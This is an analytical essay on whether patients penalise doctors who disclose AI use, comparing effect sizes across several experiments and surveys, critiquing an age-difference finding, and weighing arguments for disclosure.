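Ratings did not fall significantly in any of the four studies, and two found a significant rise on one question. In the Dutch study, the 95% confidence interval for ratings of the relationship with staff runs from a fall of 0.16 points to a rise of 0.23. In the 2025 advertisement study, administrative AI lowered ratings of trustworthiness by 0.22 points and empathy by 0.20. Both studies used 5-point scales. Their questions differed, but a fall of that size in the Dutch practices looks unlikely.

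But most of the Dutch patients did not notice the scribe, and some of the doctors usually did not explain it. Patients who didn't know about the scribe could not rate their doctor lower for using it. Hawaii is a better test because clinicians had to obtain consent. With 3,393 surveys before and 2,796 after, a fall of more than about one percentage point is unlikely, though some of those patients had visits without the scribe.

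A scribe also changes the visit itself, because a doctor who types less can look at the patient more. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. If hearing about AI lowers ratings a little and better attention raises them a little, overall ratings may not change. The overall rating is what matters to a doctor deciding whether to use a scribe, but it is not enough to show whether people penalise AI use.

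None of the four studies assigned scribes at random. The emergency clinicians may have used theirs in calmer visits, where listening is easier. In Rochester, the score for concern rose most among clinicians who used the scribe in half of their visits or fewer, though we would expect the opposite if the scribe caused the rise. The Rochester study also had no comparison group and could not match scores to individual visits. The studies give good reason to doubt that scribes badly damage patients' opinion of their doctors, but they can't rule out a small penalty for disclosure.

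### Whether lower ratings change what patients do

Even a real drop in trust might not affect anyone's health. The main evidence on this question is Birkhäuer and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of 47 studies, *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*. The overall correlation between patients' trust and their health outcomes was 0.24.

That average combines subjective outcomes, which patients rate themselves, with objective ones, such as laboratory measurements. The correlation was 0.30 for subjective outcomes and −0.02 for objective outcomes, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.03 for the latter. Patients who trusted their doctors were more satisfied and reported fewer symptoms, a better quality of life and healthier behaviour, but they did not do measurably better on objective tests.

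The subjective correlation may not reflect an effect of trust at all. Feeling better may lead people to trust their doctor more, and cheerful people may give higher ratings on every question. Even if trust caused the whole correlation, the fall in trustworthiness of about 0.3 standard deviations in the 2025 advertisement study would lower subjective outcomes by only 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 standard deviations, which is very small. The objective result is a reason not to assume that a lower rating means worse health, but it doesn't prove that trust is medically useless, since most such studies would not include patients who avoid doctors altogether.

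The same caution applies to what people say they would do. Across the 47 experiments that Webb and Sheeran reviewed in 2006, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. In the October 2026 study, willingness to follow the treatment plan fell by a little under 0.6. At the same ratio, behaviour would change by about 0.3, and perhaps by less, since participants had no real plan to follow. Patients also face obstacles that a questionnaire leaves out, such as insurance rules, long waiting lists and the bother of changing doctors.

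Yet patients can react to AI in ways that a rating of the doctor would miss. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was running, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A patient may trust the doctor completely and still leave out a fact that matters for the diagnosis. The survey answers are also only stated intentions, and they concern being recorded as much as AI. Most patients interviewed in the Dutch study said the scribe had not inhibited them.

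### Choosing a doctor one has never met

Defenders of the experiments reasonably reply that every relationship with a doctor starts with a stranger. People move house, their doctor retires, or they need a specialist for the first time. They may then choose from a list of names, a few photographs and a sentence or two about each practice, which is quite close to what participants saw in October 2026. If patients avoid a doctor who mentions using AI, that doctor has no chance to build a relationship that might have reduced their distrust.

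Patient surveys cannot detect this loss, because people who never book do not fill them in. A practice could have excellent ratings and still be losing new patients to a nearby practice.

The reply also casts doubt on the focus groups, because people who say that AI would not matter to them may still react to it. The October participants had fairly positive attitudes to AI but preferred doctors who never used it. The Duke respondents preferred the replies that AI had written, yet an AI label made them less satisfied. In both studies, random assignment revealed a reaction that people might not have reported, or even noticed, if asked directly. Stroud and colleagues' participants were probably sincere when they said that their opinion would not change, but they could still have been wrong about how they would react.

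Both sides can be right about different patients. A line about AI could deter some new patients from booking and make no difference to people who already know the doctor. No study described so far has compared new and established patients of the same doctors.

### A trial that would settle it

Such a trial would need practices that already use AI, so that only what patients hear about it varies. It would also have to be honest, so everybody would receive the usual notice before the doctor used AI in their care. The trial would vary how early and how prominently patients heard about it.

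For new patients, the practice's booking page would show a sentence about AI to a random half of its visitors, and the study would compare how many people in each group book. If 10% of visitors normally book, the study would need about 13,500 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, so many practices would have to take part.

A random half of established patients would get a personal message from their own doctor explaining the same use of AI, while the others would get only the usual notice. The researchers would count how many came back within a year, collected their prescriptions, asked for a second opinion or moved to another practice. If 80% normally return, detecting a fall to 77% would take about 2,900 patients in each group. A short questionnaire at the end would check who had taken in the information, since the Dutch study shows how easily patients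 miss it. The main analysis would still include everyone.

If bookings fell in the first test but nothing changed in the second, experiments with invented doctors would be a fair guide to how people choose a doctor but a poor guide to how they treat one they already have. If established patients also left or stopped collecting their prescriptions, this view would be wrong. If neither group changed its behaviour, the penalty would be mostly limited to questionnaire answers.

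## How large the penalty is, and compared with what

The October 2026 study reports the penalty on booking an appointment as a partial eta squared of 0.07. The 2025 advertisement study reports Cohen's d, which reached 0.41 for booking. These measures use different scales, and the October penalty is larger when both are converted to the same one. But the two studies compared AI use with different things, and the choice of comparison can greatly change the size of the penalty.

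### One scale for both studies

For two groups of about equal size, F is the square of t, the usual test statistic for a difference between two averages. Lakens gives the approximation d ≈ 2t / √N, where N is the total number of people. In the October study, the error degrees of freedom (1,022) are almost the same as the number of participants (1,030), so

d = 2 × √(F / error degrees of freedom).

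For booking, this gives 2 × √(79.40 / 1022) = 0.56.

The tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an equivalent formula that uses partial eta squared. F is the better starting point here because the published partial eta squared values are rounded, so a reported 0.01 could correspond to any d from 0.14 to 0.25. The tutorial also warns that the formula gives twice the true d if the same people rated both versions. In the October study, different people read the two statements about AI, so the formula applies.

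| Outcome | October 2026: "uses AI" against "never uses AI" | 2025: AI against no mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.34 (empathy) |
| Competence | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Would choose for next appointment | 0.56 | 0.28 to 0.41 |
| Would follow treatment plan | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Would book again | 0.53 | Not reported |
| Would recommend to others | 0.49 | Not reported |
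| Would seek a second opinion | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Travel time | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Waiting time | 0.29 | Not reported |
| Payment | 0.22 | Not reported |

The 2025 ranges include administrative AI, which the October advertisements did not mention. For booking, the 2025 figures are 0.40 for AI in diagnosis and 0.41 for AI in therapy, compared with 0.56 in October. The margin of error is about ±0.16 for the 2025 figures and about ±0.12 for the October figure, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.41 could be chance. The difference is wider for competence, with 0.47 in October compared with 0.22 for diagnosis and 0.30 for therapy in 2025.

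Most of the October results for booking, recommending and following advice are close to a d of 0.5. At that size, two bell curves still overlap by about 80%, according to *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a paper on telling liars from truth tellers. It would be hard to guess which advertisement someone had seen just from how willing they were to book. But about 69% of the people who read that the doctor uses AI would be less willing to book than the average person who read that the doctor never does, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

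A difference that is hard to see in individuals can still noticeably reduce a practice's bookings. Suppose people book only if their willingness passes some threshold, and 10% of those who read "never uses AI" pass it. With a d of 0.5, just under 4% of those who read "uses AI" would. Real bookings would probably fall by less, since intentions predict behaviour only moderately.

The October figures are also slightly inflated compared with those from 2025. Each participant rated three doctors, and the analysis of AI use uses each person's average rating. Averages of three ratings vary less than single ratings, so d is larger even if the effect in points is the same.

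Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, show how much the effect size d can depend on the number of words over which each person's response times are averaged. They used data from 1,020 people who had to recognise words on a screen. People responded about 15 milliseconds faster when a similar string of letters flashed up before the word. When they averaged each person's times over 20 words, d was 0.19. With all 420 words it was 0.87, although the advantage was still about 15 milliseconds.

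With only three advertisements, the inflation is much smaller, and it depends on how closely a person's three ratings agree. If r is the correlation between any two of those ratings, averaging multiplies the spread by √((1 + 2r) / 3). With r = 0.5, the d of 0.56 for booking would be about 0.46 for a single advertisement, and with r = 0.9 it would be 0.54. Each person rated three similar advertisements with the same line about AI, so the correlation was probably high and the correction small.

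### An experiment with both comparisons

The comparison condition matters more. In the 2025 study, the comparison group read nothing about AI, whereas in the October 2026 study it read that the doctor never uses it. Measuring how much this difference changes the result requires an experiment with both comparison groups.

Chen and Cui ran an experiment from 17 to 20 June 2024 with 1,762 American adults from Prolific who matched the population on gender, age and political affiliation. Participants imagined having "some moderate symptoms" and thinking about seeing Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise in treating their illness. A computer randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group read nothing about AI. The other three read that Doctor M did not use AI, "such as ChatGPT", used it moderately, or used it extensively when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments.

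Respondents then rated how likely they were to seek help from this doctor, using a 5-point scale. Chen and Cui converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| What participants read about Doctor M and AI | Participants | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use it at all | 435 | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 421 | 0.50 |
| Uses it moderately | 481 | 0.34 |
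| Uses it extensively | 425 | 0.30 |

The gap between a doctor who uses AI moderately and one who renounces it is 0.63 − 0.34 = 0.29. The gap is only 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16 when the comparison is a doctor described without any mention of AI. The difference of 0.13, or 45% of the larger gap, is what Doctor M gained by renouncing AI, not a penalty for using it. With groups of this size, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 55%.

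The standard deviation within each group was about 0.25, after removing the differences between groups from the published overall figure of 0.28. Trust in doctors who reported moderate AI use was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d) lower than in doctors who didn't mention AI, and about 1.2 lower than in those who renounced it. Extensive use lowered trust by only another 0.04 points compared with moderate use, so most of the loss came with the first mention of AI.

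Chen and Cui's main analysis combines the two groups without AI use and compares them with the two AI groups, so it doesn't separate the two comparisons. It gives a standardised coefficient of −0.45 for intention to seek help. This coefficient is closer to a correlation than to a d, and its t-value of 20.81, with 1,740 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a d of about 1.0. About half of the combined comparison group had read that Doctor M didn't use AI, so this figure overstates the loss for a doctor who would otherwise have said nothing.

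The coefficient was −0.40 for trust in the doctor as a professional and −0.33 for trust in the doctor as a person. In a mediation analysis, lower professional trust accounted for about two thirds of the fall in intention to seek help, although this kind of analysis cannot prove causation.

Chen and Cui predicted in advance that Republicans would be more averse to AI than other people, but Republicans' average intention fell from 0.56 without AI to 0.32 with it, almost exactly as in the whole sample. They made no prediction about which way the public as a whole would react, so they call that analysis exploratory, but the differences are still much too large to be due to chance.

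The penalty in this experiment is larger than in the 2025 advertisements, even when the comparison is with no mention of AI. The wording may be one reason. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who uses a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, which was not built for medicine. The advertisements mentioned only AI and its purpose. This experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the loss a clinic with specialised software should expect.

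The part of the gap due to renouncing AI may be more useful as a percentage than as an absolute size. If it was also 45% in the October study, the booking penalty compared with no mention of AI would be about 0.56 × 0.55 = 0.31, or slightly less after correcting for the three advertisements. The 2025 study measured that comparison directly and found 0.40 and 0.41, which agrees fairly well given the margins of error. A d of 0.3 to 0.4 is a reasonable estimate of the booking penalty for including one line about AI in diagnosis or treatment in an advertisement.

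### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

At least two things could explain the 0.13 that Doctor M gained by renouncing AI. People may like the promise, perhaps because it suggests personal attention. Or some of those who read nothing about AI may have assumed that Doctor M used it.

The second explanation can fit the numbers perfectly. Suppose 45% of the people in that group took it for granted that Doctor M used AI moderately, and the other 55% that Doctor M did not use it at all. If they reacted just like people who had been told so, their average would be

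0.45 × 0.34 + 0.55 × 0.63 = 0.50,

which is the average Chen and Cui found. In that case the promise would earn nothing by itself and would only remove a suspicion. But 45% seems high for June 2024. In the American Medical Association survey from that year, only 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. Patients could have overestimated this, but the promise itself probably had some appeal too. An experiment could find out by asking the people who read nothing about AI what they had assumed.

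The survey of Duke patients from late 2023 also included both comparisons. Satisfaction was only 0.04 points higher with the human label than with no label, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assumed a human had written the message unless told otherwise.

The two studies are too different to show that patients assumed a human in 2023 and had started to suspect AI by the middle of 2024. The Duke respondents were judging a finished message, and a label naming a human author added little to what they already expected. It is more unusual for a doctor to declare that they don't use AI "at all".

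### Which comparison fits which choice

Reis and colleagues had a good reason to use "never uses AI" as the baseline in the October study, since it kept people's own assumptions out, but this means the study measures a choice few doctors have.

A practice that already uses AI in diagnosis cannot honestly advertise that it never does, so it can only mention AI in an advertisement or leave it out. The estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 fits this decision, and the October figure of 0.56 is too high. The October figure fits better if patients are choosing between the practice and a competitor that advertises that it never uses AI.

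For a doctor deciding whether to start using AI, the relevant figure depends on what the doctor would do otherwise. The larger figure applies if the doctor would advertise not using AI, and the smaller one applies if the doctor would not use AI and not mention it.

It is unclear how many doctors could honestly make the October promise. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, over 80% of doctors reported using AI in their work, so a promise to use no AI would be true of a shrinking minority. But the October advertisements referred only to "diagnostics and therapy", and 17% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. A doctor who asks an AI platform which drug to prescribe could not truthfully make that promise, but one who uses AI only to write visit notes could, although many patients would probably take it to mean no AI at all.

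Reis and colleagues could have included both comparisons. A third statement about AI would have added four groups to their eight, or 400 people at the planned 100 per group. It would have been well worth adding, because the study could then have shown directly how much of the penalty depends on the word "never".

One problem with comparing AI use with no mention of AI is that what patients assume when a doctor doesn't mention AI can change. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly half of the respondents to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June, were not sure whether AI had already been used in their health care. Patients this uncertain may no longer assume that a doctor whose advertisement doesn't mention AI works without it.

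In the simple calculation for Doctor M, if the share of people who assume moderate AI use when told nothing rose to 80%, the average for people told nothing would fall to 0.63 − 0.80 × 0.29 = 0.40. The penalty for mentioning AI would then be 0.06 points instead of 0.16. If everyone assumed moderate use, there would be no penalty. But people would like AI no better than before, and the gap between the doctor who uses AI moderately and the one who renounces it would still be 0.29.

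The calculation probably exaggerates, since a vague assumption that a doctor uses AI may bother people less than an explicit statement. But it shows why a smaller penalty in a future study would not necessarily mean that patients had accepted AI. Cavalier and colleagues think patients may grow used to AI-written messages, which would raise ratings of AI itself. To distinguish this from a change in what people assume, researchers would need to keep a "never uses AI" group and check whether the gap between it and the "uses AI" group also shrinks.

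Doctors who advertise that they never use AI could also make patients wonder about doctors who say nothing. Research on pictures of faces has raised a similar question. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers labelled faces as AI-generated or human-made, sometimes wrongly. An early electrical response in the brain was larger for labelled faces than for unlabelled ones, with no clear difference between the two labels. The researchers say it remains to be tested whether a human-made label lowers people's confidence in unlabelled content. A simple test for doctors would show some participants only an advertisement that doesn't mention AI, and show others the same advertisement next to one from a doctor who promises never to use it.

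## Whether younger patients react more strongly

In the October 2026 study, participants under 45 minded AI in medicine more than older participants did, although one would expect people who grew up with computers to mind it less. Reis and colleagues found a larger penalty among the younger group on nine of the ten measures, from warmth and competence to how long people would wait for an appointment. The exception was the second opinion, where the two age groups reacted about equally.

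The nine tests gave F-values of at least 5.82 and p-values of at most 0.016, while F was below 1 for the second opinion. Each test compares the size of the gap between "uses AI" and "never uses AI" in the two age groups. The article charts the averages for each age group without giving figures in the text, but F allows a rough estimate of how much the gap differs between the groups.

The analysis left out anyone who did not identify as White, Black or Asian, or as female or male, so it covers at most 869 of the 1,030 participants. If about half of them were under 45, an F of 5.82 means that the penalties among younger and older participants differ by about a third of a standard deviation. With that difference, the booking penalty (d = 0.56 overall) would be roughly 0.72 among younger participants and 0.40 among older ones, and the payment penalty (0.22 overall) would be 0.38 and 0.06. Since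 5.82 is the smallest of the nine F values, the other differences would be at least as large.

Reis and colleagues suggest that addressing concerns about AI may be especially important with younger patients. That may be right, but a penalty of 0.40 is still about as large as the one in the 2025 advertisement study, so doctors shouldn't assume that older patients don't care.

### Whether the result survives correction

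The age analysis was exploratory, and Reis and colleagues did not correct it for the number of tests. They say it needs confirmation. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which they used for their preregistered tests, gives some idea of how fragile the finding is.

Suppose the ten age tests were the only ones. The threshold for the ninth-smallest p-value would be

9 / 10 × 0.05 = 0.045.

The largest of the nine p-values is 0.016, so it passes easily, and the other eight pass with it.

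But the researchers also tested whether the penalty depends on the participant's gender or race. With age, that makes three characteristics and ten outcomes, or 30 tests. If the nine age results had the nine smallest p-values of the 30, the ninth threshold would be 9 / 30 × 0.05 = 0.015, and the weakest age result, at 0.016, would just miss it. The researchers also looked at combinations of the participant's and the doctor's characteristics, which could add another 90 tests. With 120 tests, the ninth threshold drops to about 0.004, and the weakest age result would fail. The article does not give the other p-values needed to work out how many would pass.

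The result therefore depends on which tests one counts, and there is no single correct way to choose them. The nine results are all in the same direction, and they shouldn't be dismissed because one misses a threshold by 0.001. But they are closer to one finding measured nine times than to nine separate confirmations.

Reis and colleagues also used a single cut-off, at age 45. They took it from a common definition of "young adults", which is reasonable, but it puts 18-year-olds in the same group as 44-year-olds and 46-year-olds in a different one. The comparison therefore can't show whether the penalty shrinks steadily with age or is unusually large only among people in their twenties. The researchers asked for participants' ages, so they could have tested this by analysing age as a number.

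The estimated difference is also likely to be too large. In a sample this small, the two penalties had to differ by about 0.27 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true difference is smaller than that, any study of this size that finds a significant difference will exaggerate it.

### A similar sample with no age difference

Chen and Cui, whose participants liked Doctor M less when the doctor used AI, report that this aversion was consistent across age, gender and education. Like the October sample, theirs came from Prolific and had an average age of 47, but it was larger, with 1,762 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal age groups, would detect a true difference of a third of a standard deviation more than nine times in ten.

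Their evidence on age is fairly indirect, however. The article supports the claim with a chart and ten tests of pairs of characteristics, such as whether the penalty is unusual among older people with little education. None of the ten was significant, but that could happen even if age by itself makes a difference, and the article's text gives no figure for age by itself. Both teams have put their data online, so anyone could divide Chen and Cui's participants at 45 and test whether the penalty differs between the two groups.

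Both results could also be right. Young people's opinions of AI may have changed in the seventeen months between the two experiments. The experiments also differed in that Doctor M used tools "such as ChatGPT", while the October advertisements named no product.

Participants in the German eye-clinic experiments were 25 years old on average and did not penalise a doctor for using descriptive AI support, which is another reason to doubt that younger patients react more strongly. But the experiments had no older group for comparison, so they cannot show whether age matters.

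### Trusting AI, using it and wanting to be told

Trusting AI, using it, wanting to know when a doctor uses it and thinking less of a doctor who does may not all vary with age in the same way. The October result could therefore be right even if young people like AI.

The first two are from *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026), a March and April 2026 survey of 1,044 Polish adults recruited mainly through Instagram. The third is from Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important*, which breaks down by age how much Americans want their doctor to tell them about AI.

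| Question | Source | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used AI for a health matter | Wójcik and colleagues | 98% (18–24) | 69% (65 and over) |
| Trust in AI among those users, from 1 to 5 | Wójcik and colleagues | 4.09 (18–24) | 1.76 (65 and over) |
| Extremely or very important to be told | Pew Research Center | 68% (18–29) | 76% (65 and over) |
| Penalty for a doctor who uses AI | Reis and colleagues | Larger (under 45) | Smaller (45 and over) |
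| Penalty for a doctor who uses AI | Chen and Cui | About the same | About the same |

The Polish figures on trust call for some caution. Only 33 of the people who answered as users were 65 or older, and people who find a survey about AI through Instagram are not typical of their age group. The correlation between age and trust was −0.76, which is far stronger than usual for a single survey question. Wójcik and colleagues checked for duplicate and careless answers and found few problems, but they could not rule out automated or repeated responses. Younger people probably do trust AI more, but the difference may be smaller than these figures show.

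Even so, nobody in the survey said they would believe AI over a doctor. When asked whom they would believe if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an earlier suggestion from AI, 94% of all 1,044 respondents leaned towards the doctor and the other 6% were undecided. A young person can be happy to ask a chatbot about a rash and still want a doctor to form an independent opinion.

The American figures differ much less by age. The share who thought it extremely or very important to be told rises slowly from the youngest group to the oldest, and was 69% among people aged 30 to 49 and 73% among those aged 50 to 64. This counts mildly against the October result, because if younger people penalised AI use most, one might expect them to want most to be told. But people can want to be told for reasons other than distrust, such as curiosity or a belief that they have a right to know.

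*Children and adolescents’ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare* (Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues, 2026) reports a mix of these attitudes among even younger people, based on focus groups held in Germany in 2024 with 58 participants aged 8 to 17. The participants liked the idea of AI catching what a doctor overlooks, as long as the doctor made the decision. They wanted to know whether AI was involved in their care but did not insist on a detailed explanation. Some of the older adolescents trusted AI more than the doctor when doubts remained.

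Yet one participant aged 12 to 14 said of a doctor who took information only from AI, "I wouldn't have as much confidence in the doctor anymore." This participant describes the AI-use penalty, but is objecting to a doctor who has stopped using their own knowledge. The October advertisements did not describe such a doctor, though some people who saw them may have imagined one. Doctors also led the discussions, which may have made participants more inclined to defend doctors.

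### Does familiarity make people warier?

Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people may be more familiar with AI and so more aware of its limitations, which would make them more sceptical of it in medicine. The evidence for this plausible explanation is mixed at best.

Chen and Cui asked participants how often they used AI and how much they knew about it. The penalty was smaller among people who used AI more often (interaction coefficient 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). It was larger among people who said they knew more about AI, but that result was weaker and could easily be chance (−0.04, p = 0.08). Both analyses were exploratory. The two results are also hard to interpret together, because many of the people who said they knew a lot about AI also used it often (the correlation was 0.61).

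*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led survey, published in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, that also links experience with AI to acceptance of it. About a third of American adults had used AI for health care. Of these, 36.6% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI to interpret laboratory or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. College graduates were also more likely than people without a high school diploma to favour doctors using AI for second opinions (46.3% against 14.6%).

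Handler and colleagues caution that people may have tried AI because they were already comfortable with it, rather than becoming comfortable by using it. Their survey also measured opinions of AI, not of a particular doctor. But if younger people use AI more, both studies give reason to expect a smaller penalty among them. The familiarity explanation holds only if young people's knowledge of AI's faults outweighs the comfort that seems to go with using it.

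Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of actual knowledge. Chen and Cui suggest that some people who rated their knowledge highly were overconfident and underestimated what AI can do. A proper test of the explanation has to measure knowledge directly.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), which Reis and colleagues cite in support, measured how people's knowledge of AI relates to their willingness to use it. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would rely on AI for four writing assignments. Ratings were 0.05 points lower on average for each additional correct answer, or about half a point lower for ten. The same pattern appeared in a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, who said whether they would rather have AI or a human do various tasks.

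People who know more about AI do tend to be less keen to use it, as the familiarity explanation requires. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on knowledge of AI thought it more capable and feared it less, yet were less interested in AI products. Tully and colleagues conclude that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and that this awe makes them want to use it. People who know more seem to be less interested because they feel less awe, not because they have discovered that AI makes dangerous mistakes.

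In another sample of 401 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. If that holds generally, young people's greater use of AI doesn't show that they understand it better.

The type of task matters too. In the last study, less knowledgeable people were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, while more knowledgeable people were keener on it for other tasks. Medicine involves both kinds, so someone who understands AI might welcome it for measuring a tumour but dislike it for discussing whether to operate.

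The second-opinion results also count against the explanation that younger participants penalised AI use because they knew its limits. Someone who worries that AI makes mistakes has an obvious reason to ask another doctor, so if the explanation were right, a difference between younger and older participants would be most likely on this measure. It was the only measure on which the two groups did not differ.

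Reis and colleagues could check part of this with data they already have. At the end of the experiment, they asked participants how often they used AI tools and whether they saw more risks or more opportunities in medical AI. They do not report whether either answer accounts for the age difference.

### Other explanations

Young people may know more about how others use AI than about how it fails. Someone who has watched classmates hand in essays written by a chatbot may read a doctor's "we use AI tools" as an admission of cutting corners. This fits the British finding that people see those who use AI for personal tasks as lazy, although nobody has tested whether young people are quicker to link AI use with laziness.

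Younger patients may also wonder what they would be paying for. A person with a chatbot on their phone might go to a doctor for something different, and be disappointed if the doctor consults similar software. Reinhart and colleagues note that a doctor's use of AI could make a consultation seem less valuable to adolescents. This would explain why the age difference extended to payment and travel, and why patients who trust AI highly can still penalize a doctor heavily for using it.

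The older participants may simply have been unusual. A 70-year-old who answers online surveys for money is probably much more comfortable with technology than most people of 70, while a 25-year-old who does so is fairly typical. That could produce a smaller penalty among older participants even if age made no difference in the population. But Chen and Cui also recruited through Prolific and did not report such a pattern, so this cannot fully explain the result.

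Older people have also usually seen more doctors. They may pay less attention to one line in an advertisement because they have learned to judge doctors by other things. In that case the age difference would come from experience of health care, and a 30-year-old with a chronic illness should react like an older person. Participants in the October study said whether they considered themselves patients, which would allow a rough check.

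Finally, younger people may be more attracted than older people to a doctor who never uses AI, perhaps because such a doctor seems rarer to them, without disliking a doctor who does use it any more than older people do. The October study had no group that read nothing about AI, so its results can't separate a stronger attraction to one doctor from a stronger dislike of the other.

### What would settle it

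A replication should state one hypothesis in advance, that the penalty on booking gets smaller as patients get older, and should analyze age in years instead of splitting people into two groups at 45. It should include three advertisements: one that says the doctor uses AI, one that says the doctor never does, and one that does not mention AI.

A study would need about 290 people per age group for each advertisement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation between two age groups' penalties. Since first estimates tend to be too high, planning for half that difference is safer, but it takes four times as many people, or about 1,150. With two age groups and three advertisements, the total would be about 6,900 participants. Analyzing exact ages instead of two age groups would make better use of the same sample.

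Some participants in the replication should come from outside online panels. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals, partly through drop boxes, and half of those who gave their age were 48 or older. A similar approach would reach older people who never take paid surveys. The replication should also briefly test participants' knowledge of AI and ask how often they use it and how often they see a doctor.

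If the penalty fell with age only in the comparison with "never uses AI", that would mean younger patients are attracted by the promise to avoid AI. If scores on the knowledge test accounted for the age difference, that would be the first direct evidence for Reis and colleagues' explanation. If the age difference appeared in the online panel but not among patients in waiting rooms, the most likely cause would be that older people who join panels differ from other older people.

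## Whether doctors should tell patients that they use AI

Most Americans want doctors to disclose their use of AI, but doctors who disclose it get lower ratings. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider t ​ell them about using AI in their care, and only 7% said it was not too important or not important at all. Yet a line about AI in an advertisement lowers willingness to book by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, so doctors who disclose their use of AI can expect to lose some patients.

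The two findings are compatible. Some patients may want to be told about AI so that they can avoid it, just as shoppers who avoid palm oil want it on the label. Others may be curious or want a chance to ask questions. The survey did not ask people why they wanted to know.

According to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 44% of respondents chose the strongest answer, "extremely important". About half of the sample, 1,737 people, also said whether a provider's office should tell them when it uses AI for each of six tasks:

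| Task | Should tell me | No need to tell me | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People most wanted to know about tasks close to a medical decision, but more than half wanted to know even about scheduling. Respondents may have taken "make a diagnosis" to mean that the software decides, so fewer might want to be told when a doctor only checks an idea with a chatbot. They were also not asked to weigh disclosure against longer forms or time taken from the visit, and the question did not specify whether a sign at reception would be enough.

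A sign would not be enough for many people, because they also want some control over whether providers use AI in their care. In the same survey, 63% wanted more say in this, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

### Tell patients about every use

Patients who don't know that their doctor uses AI cannot refuse it, ask about it or seek a second opinion because of it. If patients have a right to decide about their own care, and AI affects that care, they seem to have a right to know about it. Honesty is another reason to tell them. A patient who thinks the doctor reached a diagnosis alone, when software suggested it, has a false belief that the doctor could correct in a sentence.

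Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* that patients should at least get a written notice, for instance on a website or in a clinic's general paperwork, even when the AI carries little risk. A notice lets patients who care about AI find out that it is being used, and other patients can ignore it. They argue that withholding the information because it might upset people risks being paternalistic.

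One study interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one American health network. In a questionnaire, council members agreed more strongly that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care (an average of 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 5) than that patients should be able to opt out (3.33).

The participants were not typical patients. Of the 21 who filled in the questionnaire, 20 were White and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital. The analysis of the interviews is also rough. The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort the answers into themes, and three of them later sorted a few interviews themselves as a check. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with Gemini was 0.34, about as low as their agreement with one another, which was 0.38. The questionnaire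 results do not depend on this sorting.

A practical objection to disclosure is that patients may never read it. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that clinics' forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them, and that patients must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. Mentioning AI deep in such a form would protect the clinic more than it would inform patients.

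Patients who do read a general notice learn only that the clinic uses AI for something. They know about as much as the people who read the one-line advertisements, and may react the same way. The doctor could instead explain each use in person, but a patient with ten minutes to discuss chest pain may not want to spend two of them on billing software.

### Tell patients when the risk is high or they can act on it

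Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Char and Xu take a more selective approach. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents the argument they published in the medical journal JAMA. They start from the American legal doctrine of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose whatever is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service.

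Doctors' use of AI seems to be material information for many patients. Mello and colleagues cite surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. Experiments on the AI-use penalty provide more direct evidence, since people's stated choices changed when they read about AI. If patients would choose differently once they knew, the information is material to them. A larger penalty therefore strengthens the case for telling them, although some doctors cite it as a reason to say nothing.

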